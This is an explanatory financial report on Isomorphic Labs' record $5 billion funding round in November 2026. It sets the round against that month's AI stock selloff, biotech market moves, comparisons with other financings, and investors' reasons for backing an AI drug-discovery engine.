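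Delays of a year or so are common in drug development, and starting a trial with the wrong molecule would be worse. Nobody outside the company knows whether it was replacing candidates with better ones, was dealing with a toxic effect, or had been too optimistic. But it has missed or nearly missed two targets in a row, which is a reason to treat the next one with caution, especially since the company advertises its speed.

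If the first trial starts in mid-2027 and proceeds at the industry's average pace, Phase 1 will end in late 2029 and Phase 2 in 2033. Investors who bought shares in May 2026 would have waited seven years for the result that matters most. A Phase 1 cancer trial may give them an earlier indication, since scans can show within months whether patients' tumours are shrinking.

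## November 2026: turmoil in the AI industry

Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November while other AI companies were rapidly losing value. BioPharma Dive's report on the round described the industry as "stumbling" because of two events, which it said had triggered a larger selloff of technology stocks. American voters had shown their anger at data centers, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI models, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips inside them, had lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both events mattered, but investors had other worries too, and the worst of the selloff came after Isomorphic announced its round on 17 November.

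### From the elections to Huang's resignation

On 3 November, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

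The Democrats also won both houses of Congress, with wins in states where many people oppose new data centers. AI stocks struggled afterwards because investors feared that tighter regulation would slow construction, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Nvidia, AI stock prices suffer as CEO Jensen Huang steps down*.

Five days later Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into Huang. Press reports had alleged that a businesswoman with whom Huang had a relationship was working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the allegation. The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Nvidia still lost about $300 billion in market value over the next three days.

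Huang resigned on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% when trading opened but closed 4.3% lower, at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 0.35% but was still slightly above its level at the end of October, so neither the elections nor the resignation had yet done much damage to the market as a whole.

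### The week of the Isomorphic round

The following week was much worse. The table gives closing levels for the S&P 500, the more technology-heavy Nasdaq composite, and the Dow Jones average of 30 large companies. The figures come from Xinhua and the Associated Press (AP), except those for 13 and 20 November, which are calculated from the weekly changes AP published.

| Date | Event | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Dow Jones |
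| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | 7,592 | 25,366 | 52,297 |
| 13 November | Last close before the week of the round | 7,562 | 25,136 | 52,348 |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | 7,176 | 23,879 | 49,097 |
| 20 November | Lowest close of the month | 6,910 | 22,618 | 48,147 |
| 25 November | Selling resumes after Huang's return | 7,183 | 23,586 | 50,183 |
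| 30 November | End of the month | 7,345 | 24,479 | 50,824 |
| 4 December | Reports of weak revenue at OpenAI | 7,297 | 24,187 | 50,761 |

On Friday 13 November the S&P 500 was about 3% below the record it set in October. From then to 20 November it fell 8.6%, and the Nasdaq fell 10%. Isomorphic Labs announced its round on Tuesday 17 November.

Nvidia reported its quarterly results on the Tuesday evening. Revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and the company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, but its shares kept falling. By 20 November they had lost more than 29% since the end of October, according to Bloomberg figures in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). That cut the company's market value by about $1.4 trillion, which implies a drop from roughly $4.8 trillion to $3.4 trillion.

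By then the selling had spread well beyond AI. More than 90% of the stocks in the S&P 500 fell on 19 November, and the index had its sixth loss in a row, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). The Dow, which depends less on technology, lost 8% over the week, almost as much as the S&P 500.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. The board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). The stock market rose sharply that day, and by the close on 24 November the S&P 500 had regained 4.2%.

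Nvidia's shares fell more than 7% on the morning of 25 November, wiping out much of their gain from Huang's return, ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported. The S&P 500 was down as much as 3.2% that day, but ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) shows that it closed only 0.3% lower and that the Dow rose. Many of the month's most alarming figures came from early trading and were much milder by the afternoon.

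Buyers returned after Thanksgiving. On 27 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). But that week was also the S&P 500's best since April 2025. The index rose again on 30 November and ended the month down about 2.6%.

On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%. Huang had faced hostile questions from senators the day before, and the news site Semafor reported that the company was likely to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly report. Investors also learned that OpenAI's annualized revenue in November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*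 (2026), and the whole index lost 1.5%, leaving it between 6% and 7% below its October record.

### Why Nvidia matters so much

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in the quarter to 25 October. Most companies that train or run large models have to buy or rent its chips. Its shares make up a large part of the main stock indexes, so a fall in its share price lowers the value of ordinary pension and index funds.

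Nvidia also finances some of its customers. It has backed several "neoclouds", young companies such as CoreWeave that fill data centers with AI chips and rent out access to them. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a neocloud. Reassured by Nvidia's backing, lenders provide another $3 billion, and the neocloud spends all $4 billion on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's $1 billion investment has led to $4 billion of sales. If AI companies then pay good prices to use the chips, the neocloud can repay its loans, and Nvidia's stake becomes more valuable. If they don't, the neocloud may default, and Nvidia could lose both its investment and a customer.

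Critics call this circular financing. They worry that some of the demand for Nvidia's chips is paid for with money Nvidia itself supplied, so its sales partly reflect its own willingness to invest. Jun Bei Liu, a portfolio manager at Ten Cap, told Reuters that Nvidia had sponsored "pretty much all" of the new cloud businesses funded this way. A new chief executive might have been less willing to continue these investments.

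The share prices fit this explanation fairly well. By 20 November the neoclouds Nebius and Iren had each fallen more than 35%, a bigger drop than Nvidia's, and CoreWeave had fallen 18%. But Huang's departure can't account for all of their losses, because these companies also had news of their own. CoreWeave's shares had jumped more than 27% on 11 November after it reported its earnings, and Nebius warned the next day that its revenue for the year would be at the low end of its forecast.

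### Separating the causes

Investors at first treated Huang's resignation as Nvidia's problem, and then as a reason to doubt the rest of the AI industry. On the day he resigned, AMD rose 5.9% and Broadcom 5.5%, because investors hoped these companies would win business from a weakened Nvidia. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital Management told Xinhua that customers would switch if AMD's or Google's chips became better than Nvidia's, and that "the demand for the chips is not going down". Four days later, AMD and Broadcom were falling along with Nvidia. In *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026), the Associated Press attributed this to concern about the whole industry.

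Those doubts predated the scandal. On 15 October, TheStreet Pro's *Is the Bottom Falling Out of the AI Trade?* described a collapse in chip stock valuations. Yields on CoreWeave's bonds had soared to distressed levels, meaning investors saw a serious risk that the company would not repay them.

The concern stems from how much large technology companies are spending. Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Their combined total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. These companies and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers, equipment, energy and long leases, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than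 $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means that they invest more than their businesses bring in. They can afford this for some time, but they need AI to earn a lot more eventually. Nvidia's excellent results did little to reassure investors that it would, because they showed that customers were still buying chips in October but not whether those customers would profit from them. Investors were so sceptical that by 12 November Nvidia's share price was only about 12 times its expected earnings per share for the next year, the lowest ratio since 2012.

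Local opposition probably had a smaller effect. A ballot measure can stop a project in one town, but the developer can often build somewhere else after a delay. Forty-one measures are a sign that suitable places may become scarce. However, the votes took place on 3 November, and the broad market didn't fall sharply until nearly two weeks later. Investors seem to have been more concerned about what the new Congress might do nationwide.

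High interest rates also put pressure on AI companies, because many of them borrow to build data centers. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences other borrowing costs, rose from 4.98% on 10 November to 5.1% on 12 November. Traders then saw a 91% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate in December. By 4 December the yield was 5.02% and traders put the chance of a rise at 95%. Both figures had changed little while share prices fell steeply, recovered and fell again, so interest rates can't explain the timing of the selloff.

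Doubt about whether AI spending will pay off therefore looks like the main cause. Associated Press' *Wall Street sees first 2-day winning streak in 3 weeks* (2026) similarly described a longstanding fear that AI would not earn enough, with other worries added to it. The doubt began before Huang left and continued after he returned. On 4 December, with Huang back in charge, AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, about as much as Nvidia, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The resignation probably determined when the selloff came and made it worse.

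### How far money had really withdrawn

A fall in share prices does not by itself take money out of an industry, because for every investor who sells a share, another buys it. Nvidia's market value fell by $1.4 trillion, but the fall didn't change how much cash the company held. The damage comes later, if companies that need new money have to sell shares more cheaply, pay more to borrow, or give up. The neoclouds were in that position, at least for a while, because they depend heavily on borrowing.

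The AI company Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November, in the middle of the worst week of the turmoil. The sale raised about $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering ever, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Isomorphic Labs had raised a sixteenth of that amount two days earlier. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares rose 17%, valuing the company at around $1.75 trillion, while the S&P 500 fell 2%.

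Anthropic's share sale is strong evidence that investors were still willing to put money into AI. Investors who order shares in a new listing can usually cancel until the company sets the final price, normally the evening before trading starts. Anthropic's buyers had seen a week of falling prices and didn't cancel. The sale may have added to the selloff, since some investors probably sold other technology shares to raise the cash.

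In the first week after the listing, the shares slipped slightly below the offer price, to about $79 by the morning of 25 November. They jumped 15.9% on 30 November, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

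Investors still favoured some AI companies, but they were not simply moving their money from weak ones to strong ones. Broadcom was up 6% for the month on 20 November, and Alphabet rose 7.4% on 30 November after the bank Jefferies ranked the company's Gemini Neon model among the best, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). But the data storage company Sandisk had lost 34% by 20 November, and Dell, which builds AI servers, had lost more than 20%. "While we're trying to pick winners and losers, it's mostly losers," Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management told Bloomberg.

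Alphabet matters most to Isomorphic Labs because it is the company's parent and one of its investors. Alphabet could have responded to its negative cash flow by cutting back on side projects. But even if it had supplied the entire $5 billion in funding, which it did not, that would have been less than 2.5% of its planned capital spending for the year. Alphabet also designs its own AI chips, so trouble at Nvidia was less of a threat to Isomorphic's supply of computing than to a neocloud's.

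Isomorphic's investors made their main decisions about the $5 billion round when the broad market had barely begun to fall. A private round usually takes weeks or months to negotiate, as investors study the company, agree on a price and have lawyers draft the documents, so the main decisions usually come well before the announcement. Jensen wrote that the investors appeared "unfazed", and they did go ahead when they might have pulled out or demanded a lower price as AI stocks weakened in early November. That suggests some confidence, but less than if they had started negotiating on 20 November.

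Venture funds also react slowly because their backers have already committed several years of money. In the last downturn, biotech shares peaked in early 2021, but venture funding for drug companies did not drop sharply until the spring of 2022. If the November 2026 selloff makes private investors more cautious, the effect might not show up in funding totals until well into 2027.

### Biotech stocks in the same weeks

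Biotech shares had already fallen. The XBI, a fund that tracks American biotech shares, reached nearly $170 in August, more than double its earlier price, according to Wu (2026) in *This week in charts*. By around 19 October it had dropped about 13%, to $147.86 (24/7 Wall St., *State Street SPDR S&P Biotech ETF (XBI) Stock Price, News & Analysis*), while the S&P 500 was still close to its record.

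The fund then recovered some of the loss and was trading at $156.90 on 9 November, the Monday after the elections (Rich, 2026, *SPDR S&P Biotech ETF (NYSEARCA:XBI) Stock Price Crosses Above Fifty Day Moving Average*). Biotech shares had therefore risen by about 6% since mid-October, even though some AI companies were already in trouble.

On 12 November, Institutional Investor's *Even as Healthcare Gets Pulled Down With AI and Tech* reported that health care and biopharma stocks had plunged along with AI stocks after the midterms. The asset manager Janus argued that the fall did not reflect the companies' condition and had made their shares attractively cheap. Janus invests in biotech, so it would be inclined to think so, but data centers and Nvidia's leadership don't affect whether a cancer drug works. Investors who lose money on one kind of share often sell others to raise cash or reduce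 their risk.

The Russell 2000 index of small American companies, many of them biotechs, fell 7.5% from 13 to 20 November, only slightly less than the S&P 500. It regained 4.7% in the next three trading days.

High interest rates are a more direct problem for drug developers, because their profits are so far away. An investor who wants a yearly return of r values a profit that will arrive in t years at:

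value today = profit / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>

If the discount rate r is 10%, a profit of $1 billion in 15 years is worth about $239 million today. If r rises to 11%, it is worth $209 million, about an eighth less. The same rise would reduce the value of a profit due in two years by less than 2%. Companies whose drugs are still in the laboratory, such as Isomorphic Labs, are therefore among the most sensitive to rates.

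By December biotech and AI shares were moving more independently. Summit Therapeutics rose 92% on 30 November after it reported encouraging data from a trial of its antibody in some patients with lung cancer. When technology shares fell sharply on 4 December, health care stocks held up better.

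## 17 November 2026: the $5 billion round and how it ranks

On 8 October, Bloomberg reported that Isomorphic Labs was in early talks about another funding round, five months after the last one. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the company hoped for a valuation between $40 billion and $50 billion. They did not give the size of the round or name any investors, according to *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026) used the lower figure. Both articles relied on Bloomberg's report, so neither confirms it.

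The talks therefore began before the selloff. On 8 October, the midterm elections were nearly four weeks away and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive was five weeks away.

Bloomberg had more detail on 4 November, the day after the elections. Dina reported that the company was now discussing raising about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion, though the sources warned that the deal had not closed and the details could change. Isomorphic Labs announced the $5 billion round on 17 November.

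So the round did not shrink in those two weeks, even though AI shares were weakening. The company did not disclose its valuation, so the price may have changed. The Chinese outlet 小饭桌 (2026) reported in *AI制药史上最大融资来了* that the completed deal valued the company at $50 billion, citing Bloomberg, but Bloomberg's sources had been describing a negotiation. People who tell reporters about a deal often have an interest in it, and a high number in the press can help a company bargain. The move from $40–50 billion to "about $50 billion" is therefore only weak evidence that demand grew during October.

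### The investors

Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, two American firms best known for backing technology companies, led the round. Andreessen Horowitz, another big Silicon Valley investor, joined them, as did "several other new investors" whom Isomorphic Labs did not name. All the shareholders that had invested in May, including Alphabet, put in more money.

Thrive Capital, which led both earlier rounds but not this one, was already a shareholder by May. Greenoaks and Sequoia had not been among the company's announced investors before, so they had less reason to want a high price. Their decision to invest is better evidence of what the company might be worth to an outsider than Thrive's second investment was. But neither firm specialises in drugs, and Sequoia, like Thrive, had invested in more than one company in the field, having bought into Chai Discovery, a direct competitor, in July.

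When the May round closed, Ben Zercher of PitchBook told BioSpace that such rounds gave technology investors a way into biotech, and that other drug companies would meanwhile keep working on treatments for patients. The November round fits this description even better, since all three new investors the company named are primarily technology firms.

Isomorphic Labs called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company accepted, but did not say how much more. The word applies whether investors offered 5% more or three times as much, and companies like to use it, so it is weak evidence of high demand.

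The biggest unknown is how much of the $5 billion came from Alphabet. As in May, the company gave no figure, so the round could be mostly outside money or mostly Alphabet funding its own subsidiary's research.

Alphabet's support is also useful in ways the total doesn't include. With Nvidia in trouble, some AI companies worried about their supply of chips. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines", according to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*.

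### What the money is for

In May the company had said it would improve IsoDDE, move its drugs towards trials and hire specialists. In November it added plans for models of "new biology", work with partners on the mechanisms of disease, a clinical development operation built around AI, and "global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering. The company did not explain what it meant by "global infrastructure", but the phrase probably covers computers and laboratories.

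The work on disease mechanisms could be the most valuable item because it could help the company choose better targets, a task that IsoDDE's published tests did not cover. Isomorphic Labs has not said how much it will spend on this work or who the partners will be.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that more than 20 programmes were under way and that he wanted to build "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". The company also plans to expand from small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", or nearly every type of drug.

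These two numbers imply very different budgets. The trial costs and success rates in the first section give the expected cost of taking one drug from the start of Phase 1 as far as it gets through the three phases:

$25 million + 0.52 × $59 million + 0.52 × 0.289 × $255 million ≈ $94 million

Twenty such drugs would cost about $1.9 billion in 2013 dollars. Even if prices had doubled since then, the $7.1 billion the company raised in 2026 would easily cover them, and partners will pay for some of the trials. A hundred drugs a year would cost $9.4 billion a year, nearly twice the November round. The FDA approves only about 50 new drugs in a typical year, so Hassabis presumably meant the number of molecules the engine could design, most of which others would have to test.

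Hassabis gave Bloomberg no new date for the first trial but said the company's regulatory submissions were on track. *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, reported that they were for the company's first cancer programme. This is mildly encouraging, because a company has to settle on a molecule before it can ask a regulator for permission to give it to people. But Isomorphic has not named the molecule or its target.

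### How much of the company $5 billion would buy

Dina's account of the Bloomberg report does not specify whether the $50 billion was pre-money or post-money. If it was pre-money, the company would be worth $55 billion after the round, and the new shares would make up:

$5 billion / ($50 billion + $5 billion) ≈ 9.1%

If the $50 billion already included the new money, they would make up:

$5 billion / $50 billion = 10%

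The difference is fairly small, and the word "about" in Bloomberg's report leaves room for an error of similar size. If the final price was $40 billion, the bottom of the October range, the new shares would be 11.1% of the company, or 12.5% if that price includes the new money. On any of these figures, the company raised $5 billion by selling a small share of itself, while young companies often have to sell a fifth or more in a single round.

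Existing shareholders bought some of the new shares, so the new investors got less than the full 9–10%. If Alphabet and the other existing shareholders together took $2 billion of the round, Greenoaks, Sequoia and the other newcomers would own between 5.5% and 6% of the company.

A valuation can also overstate a company's worth. It is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of all shares, old and new. Investors in large private rounds often negotiate extra rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold at a low price. A share with that protection is worth more than an ordinary one, so multiplying its price by the total number of shares gives too high a figure. Isomorphic Labs has not published the terms of its shares.

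### Checking the ranking

Jensen wrote in BioPharma Dive that investors had given Isomorphic Labs the year's two largest cash infusions in biotech. "Cash infusion" has no standard definition, and the ranking depends on what the term includes.

Among venture rounds, no other company came close. The next largest was apparently the $450 million round that HSBC recorded for a cancer company in Phase 3. BioSpace listed NewLimit's $435 million, then $426.3 million for Beeline Medicines, which raised it in two parts, in April and at the end of June. Beeline started with five immune-disease drugs from Bristol Myers Squibb, and the main one is in Phase 2 for lupus. Chai Discovery raised $400 million in July, Ollin $330 million, Enveda $311 million and Parabilis $305 million. Corxel, which is testing a weight-loss pill in Phase 2, raised $287 million. (The published lists don't quite agree. BioSpace's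 five largest rounds of the first half leave out both Ollin's and the one HSBC recorded.)

These eight rounds add up to about $2.9 billion, well under the $5 billion that Isomorphic Labs raised in November alone.

Stock listings were somewhat larger. Parabilis raised $670 million in June, a record for a biotech listing, and Kailera raised $625 million in April. Mentari raised $490 million through its reverse merger. Each of these was less than a third of the May round.

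Companies that are already listed can sell more new shares to the public, which bankers call a follow-on offering. Revolution Medicines, a company with late-stage drugs for cancers that depend on a family of proteins called RAS, did this in April. It sold 10.56 million shares at $142 each, for about $1.5 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), its law firm. Carey (2026), in *Revolution Medicines’ $1.5B follow-on highest to date*, called this the largest follow-on offering in the history of the industry. The banks that handled the sale then used their option to buy another 1.58 million shares, which brought the total to:

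12,147,887 shares × $142 ≈ $1.725 billion

That is less than the $2.1 billion Isomorphic Labs raised in May. But Revolution also sold $500 million of convertible notes at the same time, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The notes pay only 0.5% interest a year and fall due in 2033. Lenders accept the low rate because they can profit if the share price rises enough. Including the notes, Revolution raised about $2.2 billion (Revolution Medicines, 2026), slightly more than Isomorphic's May round.

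The table shows how the ranking changes as the definition widens. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What counts as a cash infusion | Largest rival in 2026 | Are Isomorphic's rounds the two largest? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venture rounds | Cancer company in HSBC's data, $450 million | Yes |
| Stock listings and reverse mergers | Parabilis, $670 million | Yes |
| Share sales by listed companies | Revolution Medicines, $1.725 billion | Yes |
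| Convertible notes sold alongside shares | Revolution Medicines, about $2.2 billion | No, the May round is third |

Jensen's claim is therefore right for money raised by selling shares, but wrong by about $125 million if convertible notes count too. Subtracting fees doesn't change this, because the banks would have had to keep more than 5.6% of Revolution's proceeds to bring them below $2.1 billion, and they usually charge less on such large sales. BioPharma Dive filed the article under venture financing, so Jensen probably meant private companies, and for those the claim is clearly correct.

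Drug companies sometimes borrow privately or sell a share of their future royalties, which could complicate the ranking further because lists of venture rounds leave these deals out. But a private deal of more than $2.1 billion would have attracted a lot of attention, so one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The largest established biotechs, such as Amgen, can also borrow billions of dollars by selling bonds, especially to pay for an acquisition. If "the biotech sector" includes them and a cash infusion can be any kind of debt, the May round might well rank lower than third.

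### Why acquisitions are different

AbbVie agreed to pay $10.9 billion for Apogee in 2026, and GSK agreed to pay $10.6 billion for Nuvalent. Each deal is more than twice the size of the November round, but the money goes to the acquired company's shareholders rather than to the company itself.

When Isomorphic Labs sells new shares for $5 billion, it receives the money and can spend it on computers, chemists and trials. Existing shareholders keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of a company that now has more cash. When AbbVie buys Apogee, it pays Apogee's shareholders $10.9 billion for their shares. Apogee itself receives nothing from the sale, although AbbVie may later spend heavily on Apogee's drugs.

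The $10.9 billion AbbVie agreed to pay for Apogee is the price of a whole company, so it should be compared with Isomorphic Labs' valuation, not the amount it raised. If Bloomberg's sources were right about the $50 billion, investors valued Isomorphic at more than four times Apogee's price.

Acquisitions still affect how much new money is available, because venture funds that sell a company return the proceeds to their backers, who may put some of that money into the next fund. Both numbers are therefore worth following, but adding them together would count some of the same money twice.

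### The largest biotech venture round on record

In May, the only venture round in BioCentury's database larger than Isomorphic's $2.1 billion was Altos Labs' $3 billion round in 2022. No round between May and November came close to $3 billion, so the $5 billion November round is the largest on record by a wide margin. It is still the largest after adjusting for inflation, since $3 billion in early 2022 is worth roughly $3.5 billion in 2026 dollars.

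Eluri described November as "another record-breaking venture financing" for the company. The May round had been a record only among AI drug companies.

### The share of the year's funding

Drug-discovery startups had raised $23.2 billion in 2026, according to figures that HedgeCo.Net attributed to the business news site Quartz. Isomorphic's two rounds equal about 31% of that:

$7.1 billion / $23.2 billion ≈ 30.6%

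The $23.2 billion figure is hard to check. HedgeCo.Net described it as "cited by Quartz", so it probably came from a third organisation, perhaps a data provider, that the article does not name. The article also does not define a drug-discovery startup or say whether the total includes both of Isomorphic's rounds. It was published on 18 November, one day after the announcement, so the total may have been compiled too early to include the $5 billion.

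If the $23.2 billion includes the May round but not the November one, the total is $28.2 billion and Isomorphic's share is 25%. If it includes neither, the total is $30.3 billion and the share is 23%. So the company raised roughly a quarter to a third of the money.

Other data suggest that the $23.2 billion total either uses a narrow definition or leaves out at least one of the rounds. If it included Isomorphic's $7.1 billion, all other startups would have raised only $16.1 billion in ten and a half months. J.P. Morgan counted $16.3 billion in the first six months, apparently without Isomorphic Labs. HedgeCo.Net also called 2026 a record year for drug-discovery startups. J.P. Morgan's total for 2021 was about $45 billion, so 2026 can't be a record for biopharma venture funding as a whole unless the autumn was extraordinary.

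Comparing the rounds with J.P. Morgan's 2025 figure avoids most of these problems. Venture investors put $29.1 billion into biopharma companies worldwide in 2025, and Isomorphic's two 2026 rounds equal 24% of that.

Such concentration makes funding totals a misleading guide to how ordinary startups are doing. In 2026, Isomorphic Labs' fundraising made the recovery look broader than it was. If the company didn't need another large round in a future year, total venture funding could fall by $5 billion and headlines would report a slump, even if every other company raised as much as before.

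Investment in AI drug companies also rose sharply in China, where they raised nearly 15.8 billion yuan (a little over $2 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to 小饭桌. This was more than three times the total for all of 2025 and more than the total for the previous three years. The money went to 44 companies in 57 deals, with a growing share going to a few leaders. Isomorphic Labs raised about three times as much as all 44 combined.

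### After the announcement

The stock market fell steeply in the three days after the announcement, but nobody reported any change to the deal. Investors have normally signed by the time a private round is announced, and they can't easily back out over a drop in share prices.

The round didn't start a rush into similar companies, either. On 23 November Eluri reported that biopharma investors thought the days of funding anything labelled AI were over, and that they were moving their money to clinical-stage companies. Isomorphic Labs, whose deal had just set the record, is not one. Boltz raised $110 million on 18 November, but that is a fairly ordinary megaround.

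On 19 November, two days after the funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs and Merck announced their research deal. They will look for small molecules against a single unnamed cancer target, which Morningstar reported is of "strategic importance". Partnerships like this usually take months to negotiate, so the new funding is very unlikely to have led to this one. Greenoaks and Sequoia may well have known about it when they decided to invest.

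Merck's most interesting contribution is its data, which could include results for molecules that never worked well enough for anyone to publish. Failures help a model learn what doesn't bind, and public archives contain relatively few of them. The announcement doesn't make clear whether Isomorphic Labs can keep using what its models learn from Merck's data after the project ends. If it can, the data might be worth more to Isomorphic Labs than the fee.

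Merck's fee is probably small compared with the funding round. Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront for three targets in 2024, or $12.5 million each. At the same price per target, Merck's fee for its one target would be 0.25% of the $5 billion that investors had put in two days earlier.

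## Why investors put so much money into Isomorphic

Merck paid for work on a single target, while the investors bought a share of everything Isomorphic Labs might design, presumably after seeing laboratory results that the company has not published. Outsiders have to infer the investors' reasons from press statements, their other investments and the price they paid.

### What the investors said

Greenoaks founder Neil Mehta called drug discovery "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale" in Isomorphic Labs' November announcement. He said the company was building systems that could predict complex biological behaviour and "systematically map the path to new medicines". Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, called Isomorphic's work "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and pointed to a growing set of drug candidates.

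Mehta's description helps explain why the company appeals to technology investors. If finding a drug means searching an enormous space for the best answer, it resembles problems that AI already handles well, and the company with the best models and the most computers should win. The description is fair for designing a molecule for a known target, where chemists can measure binding or solubility within days and improve the next version. But a model has far less to optimise when the question is whether blocking the target will help patients. In Timmerman Report, Shaywitz compared AI researchers' focus on finding molecules to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

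In May the investors talked more about people. In Isomorphic Labs' announcement that month, Krishna Yeshwant of GV called the staff "the premier group at the intersection of AI and drug discovery". He also expected the company's medicines to be "better understood earlier in the process". That claim is more useful than the praise because it's testable. If the company understands its drugs better before trials, fewer of them should fail.

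Ruth Porat, who oversees Alphabet's investments, was the most careful. She spoke of "early promise" and an "encouraging" trajectory in the same press release where Jaderberg declared that the engine works. Executives of listed companies tend to speak cautiously anyway, but Porat probably knows as much about Isomorphic Labs as any shareholder.

### A general engine instead of one drug

"Success isn't just coming up with one medicine," Hassabis says on Isomorphic Labs' website. He wants a systematic way to design medicines for many diseases, and at his most ambitious he talks of "hundreds of drugs a year."

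In a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, Jaderberg said that much of the earlier machine learning in chemistry used what he calls local models. A team collects data on one target or one class of molecules, trains a small neural network on it, and uses the predictions to choose the next compounds to make. For the next target, it needs new data and a new model. AlphaFold 3 works on any protein and any small molecule without retraining. A company with enough models like that can pay to develop them once and use them in every programme. That's the main reason an investor might value Isomorphic Labs at far more than its current programmes are worth.

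But the engine isn't finished. Jaderberg said finishing it would take "half a dozen AlphaFolds", meaning breakthroughs that each make predictions of a different basic property as accurate as an experiment. He said the company had made significant breakthroughs in structure prediction and "other key areas", but he didn't say how many of the half-dozen it had achieved.

The number of programmes has not grown very fast either. Buntz counted 17 active programmes in May, and Hassabis put the number at more than 20 in November. If the two counts cover the same things, the company added only a handful in six months. It might add them faster with $5 billion more to spend, but it is still far from adding hundreds a year.

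A general engine also does little to cut the cost of each drug's trials, so the case for the platform is much stronger if the engine raises the share of drugs that succeed in patients.

### The DeepMind name

Zercher, the PitchBook analyst, told BioSpace that Isomorphic seemed to operate outside the usual rules because of Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo".

Investing on the strength of a leader's reputation can be sensible. An investor who can't judge a molecule can still look at the record of the people designing it, and Hassabis's is extraordinary. Jaderberg told Sequoia Capital that at a party for DeepMind's first paper in *Nature*, Hassabis predicted dozens more papers and Nobel Prizes. About ten years later, Hassabis had won a Nobel. But people tend to retell the predictions that came true. Hassabis also hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, and that didn't happen.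 DeepMind could also check its predicted protein structures quickly, so its success with them may be a poor guide to how well Isomorphic's drugs will work in patients.

Reports conflict on Hassabis's current job, mainly because it changed during 2026. In May Buntz correctly described him as leading both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. In August Hassabis announced that he would become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist while remaining chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, according to 董's article *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判* on a Chinese financial news site. So DeepMind and Isomorphic no longer share a chief executive.

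The change might give Hassabis more time to work on drugs. Fortune (2026) reported in the spring that he regularly worked until 4 a.m., partly because he was leading AI at Alphabet. But chief scientist of Alphabet is also a big job, and investors who are paying for his judgement are getting only part of his attention.

### Alphabet as parent and investor

Alphabet reportedly supplied a large part of the May round, according to 董, and Hassabis declined to disclose Alphabet's stake or Isomorphic's valuation at the time. Alphabet's growth fund, CapitalG, had not invested in Isomorphic before that round, according to the *Isomorphic Labs* page on its website.

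Outside investors gain a lot from Alphabet being Isomorphic's parent company. Alphabet can lend scientists and computers to Isomorphic, and it has money and its reputation at stake, so it's unlikely to let the company run out of cash after one bad trial.

Alphabet's participation is weak evidence that the price was reasonable. Most investors in a round want to pay as little as possible, but an owner with a large existing stake benefits when outsiders pay more. Suppose outsiders invest $3 billion and nobody else takes part. At a pre-money valuation of $25 billion, they get 10.7% of the company, and at $50 billion, they get 5.7%. The higher price leaves Alphabet with a larger share and makes that share look more valuable.

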